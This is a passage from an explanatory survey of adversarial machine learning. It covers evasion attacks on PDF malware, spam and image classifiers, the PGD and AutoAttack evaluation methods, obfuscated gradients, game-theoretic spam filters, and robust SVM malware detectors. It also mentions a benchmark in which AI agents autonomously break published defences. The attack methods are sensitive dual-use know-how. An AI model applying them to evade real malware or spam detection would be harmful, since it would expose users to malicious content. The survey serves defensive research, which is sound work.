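# Training classifiers to resist evasion attacks: the main methods and what they cost

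## Evasion attacks and how resistance to them is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. A machine-learning classifier learns its sorting rule from labelled examples during training, then applies the rule to new inputs at test time. An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that the trained classifier gives the wrong answer. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training data. Secure learning is training that accounts for the attacker's possible changes to inputs from the start.

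Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, studied detectors for PDF files that carry malicious code. Such a detector turns a file into a list of numbers, its features, and combines them into a score. It labels the file legitimate if the score is negative and malicious otherwise. The attacker can add content to the file but cannot feasibly remove any, so they repeatedly make the additions that lower the score fastest until it drops below zero. The detector then lets the file through with its malicious code intact. A careful attacker pushes the score well below zero, because otherwise a small shift of the threshold would catch the file again. Biggio and colleagues found PDF detectors easy to evade this way. Their method works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, which is the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature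 changes.

The problem is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. The PDF study first appeared at a conference in 2013. Interest grew sharply from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues made deep networks mislabel photographs with changes too small to see. Most of the standard tests since then have used image classification.

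### Threat models and budgets

Calling a classifier "robust" means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The PDF attacker wants to evade detection. In Biggio and Roli's scheme, other attackers want to make the system useless to its legitimate users or to extract private information from it. An attacker may also need one particular wrong label, or accept any wrong label.

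Attackers also vary in how much they know about the classifier. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the trained parameters. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of classifier, trains a stand-in on similar data, and hopes that inputs that fool the stand-in will also fool the target. A black-box attacker can do little more than query the classifier and read its answers. Researchers usually test defences against a white-box attacker because that is the worst case.

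Specifying what the attacker can change is harder. For PDF files, the rule might be that the attacker can add content but not remove it. For spam, Biggio and colleagues suggest capping the number of altered words so that the message keeps its meaning. For images, researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of all the changes taken together. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it uses ε = 4/255 in ℓ∞. Colour values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up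 to eight steps.

These two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget, however, allows an attacker to change one colour value alone by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Resistance in one norm is therefore weak evidence of resistance in the other. Neither norm covers attacks that rotate the image or shift its colours. Croce and colleagues chose budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same, and they treat resistance within them as necessary but not sufficient.

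### The min-max objective and its two bounds

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole problem into one formula. Ordinary training chooses the classifier's parameters θ so as to make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label y of an input x. Their version minimises the loss on the worst change the attacker could make:

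$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the data distribution, and S is the set of changes δ within the budget. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If training could bring the whole expression close to zero, changes in S would almost never fool the classifier.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum is easy to compute. The worst ℓ∞ change moves every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the correct class's score, so that score drops by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Neural networks have no such formula. Their loss as a function of δ has many separate peaks, and an uphill search can stop at one with no sign that a higher one exists. A fast exact method is also unlikely to be found. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the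 exact share of inputs that survive every allowed change is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known algorithm keeps its running time manageable on all cases as the problem grows.

Researchers therefore replace the maximum with something they can compute, from below or from above:

$$L(\theta,\, x+\hat{\delta},\, y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\;\le\;\overline{L}(\theta,\, x,\, y)$$

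The δ̂ on the left is a change that some attack has found. It is one of the allowed changes, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum. The right-hand side uses a relaxation, a simpler mathematical stand-in for the network whose possible outputs include everything the real network could produce on the allowed inputs, and usually more. Its worst case is therefore at least as bad as the true one. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs that an attack has altered, reduces the left-hand side, while certified training reduces the right-hand side.

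Attacks give a lower bound on worst-case loss but an upper bound on robust accuracy, and relaxations do the reverse. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 unaltered test images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 90%. If attacks break 35 of those 90, the measured robust accuracy is 55%. A stronger attack could only lower this figure, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If a relaxation proves 30 images safe, this certified accuracy of 30% is a lower bound. The true value is between 30% and 55%, and 25 images have neither a successful attack nor a proof of safety. Complete verification, which searches exhaustively for one or the other, could settle these cases given enough time, but it does not scale to large networks.

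Croce and colleagues rank classifiers only by their accuracy under attack, arguing that certified accuracy is often far below true robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained for certification. This is reasonable, but it makes the ranking only as reliable as the attacks.

### PGD and AutoAttack

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the attack on which most others build. In its ℓ∞ form each step is

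$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,\,x^{t},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The search usually starts at a random point within the budget. The gradient gives the direction that raises the loss for each colour value. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then brings any value outside the budget back within it before the next step. In ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

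Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The loss peaks it reached were far apart but similar in height, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture proved too optimistic for other people's networks.

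In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced PGD's failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which makes the loss level off early. The other is the usual loss function, cross-entropy, which equals −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. When p is almost exactly 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. On one published CIFAR-10 network, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work and lowered the measured robust accuracy.

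Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of these uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences that stays the same when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the published one in all but two cases. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 classifiers. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but did not claim that it was the strongest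 possible attack.

### Why a measured robust accuracy can be too high

A defence can stop PGD by disrupting the gradient it follows, even though inputs that fool the classifier still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens. The defence may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. It may add randomness, so that the gradient from any single run is misleading. Or it may pass the input through such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

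"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Attacks that approximated the missing gradients or averaged over the defences' randomness defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients.

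Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs. Gradients are probably misleading if:

- a one-step attack beats a many-step one
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one
- an attack with no budget limit still fails on some inputs
- random guessing finds changes that the gradient search missed
- a larger budget does not bring more success

Other researchers began to treat the absence of the signs on this list as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases of gradient obfuscation, as the original paper had warned.

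By 2020 almost every new defence came with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested thirteen published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although nearly all had already gone through adaptive tests. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Developers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

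AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. It measured a robust accuracy of 18.5% for one network on the RobustBench ranking, but the organisers reduced this to 7.4% just by running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. They exclude randomised classifiers, classifiers with zero gradients and classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input from the ranking, because no standard test works reliably on them.

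The claim that breaking defences cannot be automated now looks too strong. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which AI agents must break published defences on their own. The paper counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Its final version reports that the best combination of agents broke 37% of defences in their original research code and 87% of defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises. Those agents date from 2025, so the figures are best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now.

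### What recent evaluations ask for

The basic advice has changed little since a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and others, which recommends using adaptive attacks, using several kinds of attack, and checking that each has run long enough to stop improving. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still cites that checklist and measures robustness with AutoAttack at a range of budgets.

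Newer work shows that the testing software also needs testing. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks using equal amounts of computation and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. The step-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. A developer who used the second library would overestimate a classifier's robustness.

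Testing at a single budget can also mislead. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each input, which gives robust accuracy as a curve over all values of ε. The curves of different classifiers cross, so their ranking depends on the budget. Varying the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 moved 17 defences by five or more places. The researchers also object that AutoAttack gives no way to tell whether a defence is strong or the attack was weak, and they propose comparing each test with the best result from a large pool of attacks. This helps, but the result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack outside the pool might succeed where those in it fail.

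In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) candidly tested a detector, a second network trained to reject inputs that seem to have fooled the classifier. They used only ℓ∞ attacks in training, then attacked both networks together. On CIFAR-10, about 57% of the altered images that fooled the classifier also got past the detector under three ℓ∞ attacks, two of them unseen in training. Under an ℓ2 attack, about 96% did. Testing with ℓ∞ attacks alone would have made the detector look far better than it is. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judge that many evaluations lack rigour and that even robustness to small changes remains largely unsolved after a decade.

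### Assumptions, implementation and cost

Even when accuracy has been measured soundly, whether a method is worth using also depends on what it assumes, how hard it is to implement, and how its computation grows with the size of the network and its inputs. A guarantee for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 offers little protection against an attacker who can make other changes, and some theories also assume that the attacker has particular aims or that the classifier has a particular form. The gap between the two software libraries shows how much a small difference in code can matter, and such errors tend to make the defence look stronger than it is. Training against a ten-step PGD attack takes ten extra forward and backward passes through the network for every ordinary one, or roughly eleven times the computation.

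## Spam filters trained as a game against the attacker

Spam filtering was the first field in which researchers modeled the attacker during training. Disguising an email takes effort, and spammers lose sales if the message stops making sense, so there is a limit to how far they will go. A developer who knows that limit can work out what spam will look like after spammers have reacted to the filter, and train on that instead. Developers can use game theory for this because it studies situations where each player's best move depends on what the other does.

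### Naive Bayes against the cheapest disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, started from naive Bayes, then the standard spam classifier. It treats each word as a separate piece of evidence with the score

$$s(x_i)=\ln\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legitimate})}$$

The filter adds up these scores, adjusts for the overall share of spam, and blocks the email if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Dalvi and colleagues gave the developer 1 point for a correct decision, −1 for missed spam and −10 for a blocked legitimate email. With these values, the filter should block an email only if it is at least 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. If the penalty for blocking a legitimate email is 1,000 points, the ratio rises to about 500.

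The spammer wants the set of changes that brings the total below the threshold with the smallest loss of payoff. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but rounding the scores to whole steps makes a fast search possible. The spammer then compares that loss with the value of delivery. In the experiments, a delivered email was worth 20 and each added word subtracted 1, so a spammer would add up to 20 words and would leave the email unchanged if it needed more.

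The developer can now recompute the filter. Legitimate email stays the same, and only the probability of seeing a given email x′ as spam changes:

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

A(x) is the spammer's best version of x. If an email that scores just under the old threshold is the best disguise for many different spam emails, the new filter adds up their probabilities and blocks it. An email that looks like spam but would have been easy to disguise is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it. Checking every possible original would take too long, so the filter counts only those that differ from the received email x′ in one feature.

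The main test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. At the 10-point penalty, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spam emails. When the spammer could add words, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the recomputed filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 and the recomputed filter missed 164.

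These are large gains, but the spammer in this test attacks the original filter without knowing that the developer has replaced it. By the standards of later work, this is not an adaptive attack. Dalvi and colleagues also ran a version with repeated rounds, in which the spammer kept learning a naive Bayes copy of the latest filter. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The innocent words that the spammer added became common in spam and stopped helping, so the spammer dropped them, and they began to look innocent again.

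Both players also know each other's costs and the filter's exact probabilities. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the spammer's perfect knowledge unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues had conceded that such knowledge was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess.

### The zero-sum version

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, did without a model of the attacker's costs. Their attacker can delete any K features from each input, which means setting them to zero, and always does as much damage as possible. The classifier is linear, with weights w, and the label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Training solves

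$$\min_{w}\;\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\;\max_{\alpha_i}\Big[1-y_i\,w\cdot\big(x_i\circ(1-\alpha_i)\big)\Big]_+$$

where each entry of αᵢ is 1 for a deleted feature and 0 otherwise, the entries add up to K, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The bracket with the plus sign is the hinge loss. It is zero when the email is on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score gets worse. The first term discourages large weights, and C sets the balance between the two. This is a min-max objective with deletions in place of a budget ε. It is also a zero-sum game, since whatever the attacker gains, the developer loses.

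The worst deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. Training against this deletion keeps the classifier from relying on a few words. The training problem is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve to the global optimum, but the number of variables grows with the number of emails times the number of features. For an ordinary support vector machine (SVM), the usual linear classifier trained with hinge loss, it grows only with their sum. Globerson and Roweis considered their method practical up to about 1,000 emails and 1,000 features.

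The researchers trained their filter on 50 emails from a public spam collection with 57 features. It made fewer errors than an SVM, even when they deleted no features. On one researcher's own email, the advantage lasted up to about 20 deletions, after which both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class. Two choices in the tests favored the method. The researchers deleted features at random, which is weaker than the attack in the formula, and they chose K using held-out emails with the same amount of deletion as the test set, although a real developer would not have such emails.

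### The Nash prediction game

A spammer wants sales, and a mail provider wants to block spam without losing legitimate email. These aims conflict without being exact opposites. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, argued that treating them as opposites makes a filter too pessimistic. They gave each player a separate cost:

$$J_{\text{dev}}=\sum_i c_i\,\ell_{\text{dev}}(w\cdot\dot x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_{\text{dev}}}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

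$$J_{\text{send}}=\sum_i k_i\,\ell_{\text{send}}(w\cdot\dot x_i)+\frac{\rho_{\text{send}}}{2n}\sum_i\lVert \dot x_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

The developer chooses the filter's weights w. The second player, who stands for all senders of both spam and legitimate mail, changes each of the n training emails xᵢ into ẋᵢ. The factors cᵢ and kᵢ set how much each email matters to each player. In the logistic version, the developer's loss for an email with label y and score z is log(1 + e^(−yz)). The senders' loss is log(1 + e^z), which is large when the filter is likely to block the email, plus a penalty for changing emails, scaled by ρ_send. Both players want legitimate mail delivered, so senders have little reason to alter it.

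Both players move at the same time. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Three conditions guarantee that one exists:

- **Convex, smooth losses.** Each loss must curve upward or stay straight as the score changes, with no kinks. Otherwise a player's best reply can jump suddenly from one move to another, and there may be no stable pair. Counting errors as 0 or 1 breaks this condition.
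- **Strongly convex penalties.** The penalties on large weights and on altered emails must curve upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount. This gives each player exactly one best reply. Without it, a player may have several equally good replies and no reason to prefer the one that keeps the pair stable.
- **Closed, bounded and convex sets of moves.** Any point between two allowed moves must also be allowed. Without limits, the players could keep escalating forever. Real words break the convexity requirement, since an email contains a word or does not. Brückner and colleagues allowed values in between, and expected this to make the filter somewhat too defensive.

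A single equilibrium requires three more conditions. First, the two loss functions must have the same curvature at every score, as the logistic pair does. Brückner and colleagues call this restriction crucial, because there may be several equilibria if the losses differ arbitrarily. Second, the two players' penalties must be strong enough in combination. In the logistic game with equal weights on all emails, ρ_dev × ρ_send ≥ 1 is sufficient. If the senders' penalty for changing emails is small, the developer must penalise large filter weights more heavily, or the players' reactions to each other can outweigh the penalties. Third, either both players must give each email the same weight, or the penalty for altering one email must not depend on changes to the others. The squared distance in the formula meets the latter requirement. If neither holds, the proof fails, although the equilibrium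 might still be unique.

Uniqueness matters because players who aim for different equilibria can both end up with arbitrarily bad results. Kanzow found an error in the uniqueness proof that Brückner and Scheffer published in 2009, and the 2012 conditions replace that proof. These conditions guarantee a unique equilibrium but are stricter than necessary. In experiments, every run still reached the same equilibrium when the product of the penalties was a quarter of the required value. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

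Even when the game has a unique equilibrium, playing it is sensible only if each player knows both cost functions, minimises their own cost, and moves without seeing the other's move. A spammer who sends test emails to see what gets through breaks the last assumption.

### When the spammer can see the filter

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modelled that spammer. In a Stackelberg game one player commits first, and the other sees the move before replying. Here the developer goes first:

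$$\min_w\;\max_{\dot X\in B(w)} J_{\text{dev}}(w,\dot X),\qquad B(w)=\arg\min_{\dot X}J_{\text{send}}(w,\dot X)$$

B(w) is the set of the senders' best replies to the filter w. If several replies are tied for best, the maximum means that the developer prepares for the one that is worst for the developer. The game does not require a unique equilibrium, and it allows the spammer to know everything about the filter. It assumes that the developer knows the senders' costs and that the senders choose a best reply. If they do something else, the developer's calculation no longer holds.

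Solving one optimisation problem inside another is NP-hard even when both are linear. Brückner and Scheffer made the problem manageable by imposing two conditions. First, the senders' loss must be convex and differentiable, so that the senders have one best reply to each filter and it can be found with calculus. Second, every point in the feature space must correspond to a real input. Otherwise the filter trains against emails that nobody could write, which can easily happen when features record whether a word is present.

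Under these conditions, the best reply moves each email along the weight vector, to ẋᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, so training only has to find one number τᵢ per email. If the senders' loss is the score itself and all emails matter equally, every score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ_send. Training the filter is then equivalent to training an SVM that requires a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail. With the logistic loss, the problem is harder, and standard solvers find only a locally optimal filter.

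### Results on real email

Both papers used the same four email collections and trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails. They measured accuracy with the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. A perfect filter scores 1. Brückner and colleagues first compared ordinary logistic regression with their Nash version of it, on unaltered email and on email altered by senders who play their equilibrium strategy.

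| Collection | Emails | Unaltered: ordinary | Unaltered: Nash | Altered: ordinary | Altered: Nash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Email provider | 169,612 | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Authors' own email | 108,178 | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's email, the Nash filter lost 0.033 without an attack and gained 0.013 with one. It would have a net gain on average only if senders played the equilibrium strategy more than about 70% of the time. On the mailing lists, that threshold is about 14%.

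In a second test, filters were trained on the oldest emails in each collection and tested on the later ones in chronological order, in 20 blocks per collection, or 80 in all. The Nash SVM did significantly better than an ordinary SVM in 65 blocks and worse in 2. Compared with an SVM trained for worst-case deletions, it did better in 57 blocks and worse in 3. The game-based filters had little advantage on TREC 2007, which covers only a few months. In Brückner and Scheffer's version of this test, the logistic Stackelberg filter did better than an ordinary SVM in 69 blocks and worse in 6, but it did better than the Nash filter in only 16 and worse in 14, so the order of moves made little difference.

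The comparison supports dropping the zero-sum assumption, at least for this kind of data. It is weaker evidence that the filters are secure, because the spammers in these collections were reacting to the filters of their own time and none were trying to defeat the ones tested here. The test measures how well a filter copes with years of change in spam.

The gains also shrank as the training set grew towards 3,200 emails. One of the two methods for solving the Nash game took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

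### What happens if the developer misjudges the spammer

An invented example shows how much depends on the spammer's payoff. A spammer sends 100 emails, either all plain or all disguised, and earns 1 for each one delivered. Disguising them lowers the spammer's payoff by d. The developer can use a standard or a strict filter and loses 1 for each spam email delivered. The strict filter also blocks two legitimate emails, and the developer loses 10 for each.

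| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Standard filter | 10 delivered; developer loses 10 | 60 delivered; developer loses 60 |
| Strict filter | 5 delivered; developer loses 25 | 15 delivered; developer loses 35 |

Suppose the developer commits to a filter first. Disguise gets 50 more emails past the standard filter, so the spammer uses it if d is below 50. It gets only 10 more past the strict filter. If d is 49, the developer's loss is 60 with the standard filter and 25 with the strict one, so the strict filter is better. If d is 51, the spammer sends plain email either way, and the standard filter is better, with a loss of 10.

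An error of 2 in the estimate of d is therefore enough to change the best choice, and overestimating d does more harm than underestimating it. Underestimating d raises the developer's loss from 10 to 25, while overestimating it raises the loss from 25 to 60. A developer who treats the game as zero-sum ignores d, picks the strict filter and never loses more than 35.

If both players move at once and d is 30, no pair of moves is stable. The spammer disguises email to get past the standard filter, the developer switches to the strict filter, the spammer goes back to plain email, and the developer returns to the standard filter. Dalvi and colleagues saw the same kind of cycle in their repeated game.

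### Do real attackers play these games?

Biggio and Roli object that real attackers may not have the objectives these games assign to them. The history of spam supports this objection. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled spammers who add or replace words. A year later, spammers began putting their text inside attached images. Filters learned to recognise known images and to read the text in new ones, and spammers responded by adding noise to the images. Because the game only covered changes to words, even a perfect estimate of the spammer's costs would not have helped.

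Brückner and colleagues had a related problem with their Nash game. They tried to use the most recent training emails to estimate ρ_send, which sets how heavily senders are penalized for changing their emails. Changing ρ_send had almost no effect on accuracy on those emails but a much stronger effect on later email. They concluded that ρ_send is difficult to estimate without labelled examples of future spam or other knowledge about the senders, and fixed it at a value that had generally worked well.

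One response is to include the uncertainty in the model. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which shares its main title with the work of Dalvi and colleagues, revisits their game using adversarial risk analysis, in which the developer assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible payoffs instead of assuming one. In the example above, the developer should choose the standard filter only if they are at least 70% sure that d is above 50. This handles the unequal losses sensibly, but the developer needs a basis for the probabilities, which still cover only the moves the developer has thought of.

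Another response is to let the players randomise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) derives randomised classifiers as equilibria of a non-zero-sum game. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) extends the Nash prediction game so that each player chooses a probability distribution over moves. It gives conditions under which the equilibrium is unique and tests the method on handwritten digits, spam and PDF malware.

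A game with no equilibrium in fixed moves can have one when the players randomise. With d at 30, the developer uses each filter half the time, and the spammer disguises three batches in eight. But the right mixture for the developer still depends on the spammer's payoff. If d were actually 20, the spammer would disguise every batch, and a developer using each filter half the time would lose 47.5 on average, compared with 25 using only the strict filter.

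Biggio and Roli also object that generating enough attacks to represent what an attacker might do takes too much computation when inputs have many features. A spammer who can add any 20 words from a list of 1,000 has more than 10⁴¹ options. This is a serious problem for methods that sample attacks, but less so for the games above, which can calculate the best reply directly because their classifiers are simple. The provider's emails had 541,713 features, and Brückner and colleagues first compressed them to as many dimensions as there were training emails. With deep networks, training has to search for attacks instead of calculating the best reply.

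*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) revives the idea of separate objectives in that setting. It starts from the fact that neither player can optimize the number of errors directly, because the error on each example jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient. Both therefore use cross-entropy, an upper bound on the error. This suits the developer, since lowering the bound also limits the errors, but it is a poor objective for the attacker, who can raise the bound without causing any errors.

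Suppose a classifier chooses among ten classes. For one altered image, it assigns the correct class a probability of 0.11 and every other class 0.10 or less, so it is still right, although the cross-entropy is 2.2. For another, it assigns the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so it is wrong with a cross-entropy of only 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first image and misses the successful attack.

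Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the difference between a wrong class's score and the correct class's score. This difference is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. The attacker searches once for each wrong class and keeps the best result. The developer still minimises cross-entropy. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, this attack came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack in far fewer steps.

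Training with it brought smaller gains. Robust accuracy under the new attack peaked at 44.5%, compared with 43.6% for ordinary PGD training, and was still 44.4% at the end of training, when the PGD-trained network had fallen to 40.2%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates the argument, also describes the method's robustness on CIFAR-10 only as competitive. The method also has to search once for each wrong class, which means nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on a task with 1,000 classes.

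This work does not answer the question that Biggio and Roli raised. It gives the two players separate objectives because of how computers optimise, and the attacker still wants only a wrong label within a fixed budget. The model describes a spammer who cares about sales, or who finds a move outside the budget, no better than the earlier models did.

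## Malware detectors with evenly spread weights

The games in the previous section depend on a guess about what the attacker wants. The min-max objective requires only a limit on how much the attacker can change, and for a linear classifier it requires no search for attacks. The damage an attacker can do to such a classifier depends on how it spreads its weights over the features. In 2017 researchers used this to build a more secure detector for Android malware, and others have since tested it against much stronger attacks.

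### The worst change to a linear classifier's input

A linear detector gives an app the score w·x + b, where x lists the app's features, w holds their weights and b is a constant. Let the label y be +1 for malware and −1 for a legitimate app. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the detector is right, and the hinge loss is [1 − margin]₊, as in the spam filters above. An attacker who adds δ to the features changes the margin by y w·δ. If the length of δ in some norm cannot exceed ε, the attacker can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖∗, where

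$$\lVert w\rVert_*=\max_{\lVert u\rVert\le 1} w\cdot u$$

is the dual norm of the weights. The hinge loss never falls as the margin shrinks, so the change that lowers the margin most also gives the highest loss:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big[1-y\,(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)\big]_+=\big[1-y\,(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*\big]_+$$

The right-hand side is the exact solution to the inner maximization in the min-max objective. Each kind of attack has its own dual norm, so each favours a different kind of classifier.

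| Norm of the budget | What the attacker does | Dual norm of the weights | Weights that keep it small |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Changes every feature a little | Sum of absolute weights | A few non-zero weights |
| ℓ2 | Stays within a Euclidean distance | Euclidean length | Fairly even weights |
| ℓ1 (sum of absolute changes) | Changes a few features a lot | Largest absolute weight | Many weights of equal size |

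Suppose an app has three suspicious features, x = (1, 1, 1), and two detectors have weights (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Both give the app a score of 3. If an attacker removes the feature with the largest weight, the first detector's score drops to 0 and the second's only to 2. Removing one feature changes x by an ℓ1 distance of 1, so the drop equals the detector's largest weight, which is 3 for the first and 1 for the second.

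Spreading the weights evenly does not help against every attack. An attacker who can lower all three features by 0.5 lowers both scores by 1.5, because each detector's weights add up to 3. Even weights can also waste information when one feature is a reliable sign of malware on its own. An app with only the first feature scores 3 on the first detector and 1 on the second, so with a threshold of 2 the second detector misses it.

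### One budget for the whole training set

The formula above gives every training example its own budget. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied an attacker who has a single budget c to share among all the training examples. They proved that

$$\max_{\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le c}\;\sum_i\big[1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big]_+=c\,\lVert w\rVert_*+\sum_i\big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big]_+$$

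provided that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. In that case at least one example is always on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss rises in direct proportion to the fall in the margin. The attacker can spend the whole budget on that example and add c‖w‖∗ to the total, and no other way of spending it does better. With the Euclidean norm, the right-hand side is the ordinary SVM. Textbooks usually square the norm, which gives the same classifiers once c is adjusted.

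The penalty is therefore inside each bracket when every example has its own budget, and outside the sum when they share one. Suppose three examples have margins of 2, 0.5 and −0.5, the dual norm is 1 and the budget is 0.6. Without an attack, their losses are 0, 0.5 and 1.5, for a total of 2. With separate budgets, the losses become 0, 1.1 and 2.1, for a total of 3.2. The first example's loss stays at 0 because its margin is wide enough. With a shared budget, the total is 2.6.

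Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too pessimistic, because m examples with a budget of c each could change by mc in total. That objection is fair if the changes are random noise, but weaker for evasion, because every malware author can alter their own file. Developers can use the theorem to see which penalty corresponds to which kind of change, but it does not show that an ordinary SVM resists evasion attacks.

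### Sec-SVM

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis, Melis and colleagues applied this to Drebin, a 2014 malware detector light enough to run on a phone. Drebin reads an app's code and its manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions, without running the app. Each feature records whether a particular item is present, such as permission to send text messages or a specific web address. A linear SVM then classifies the app.

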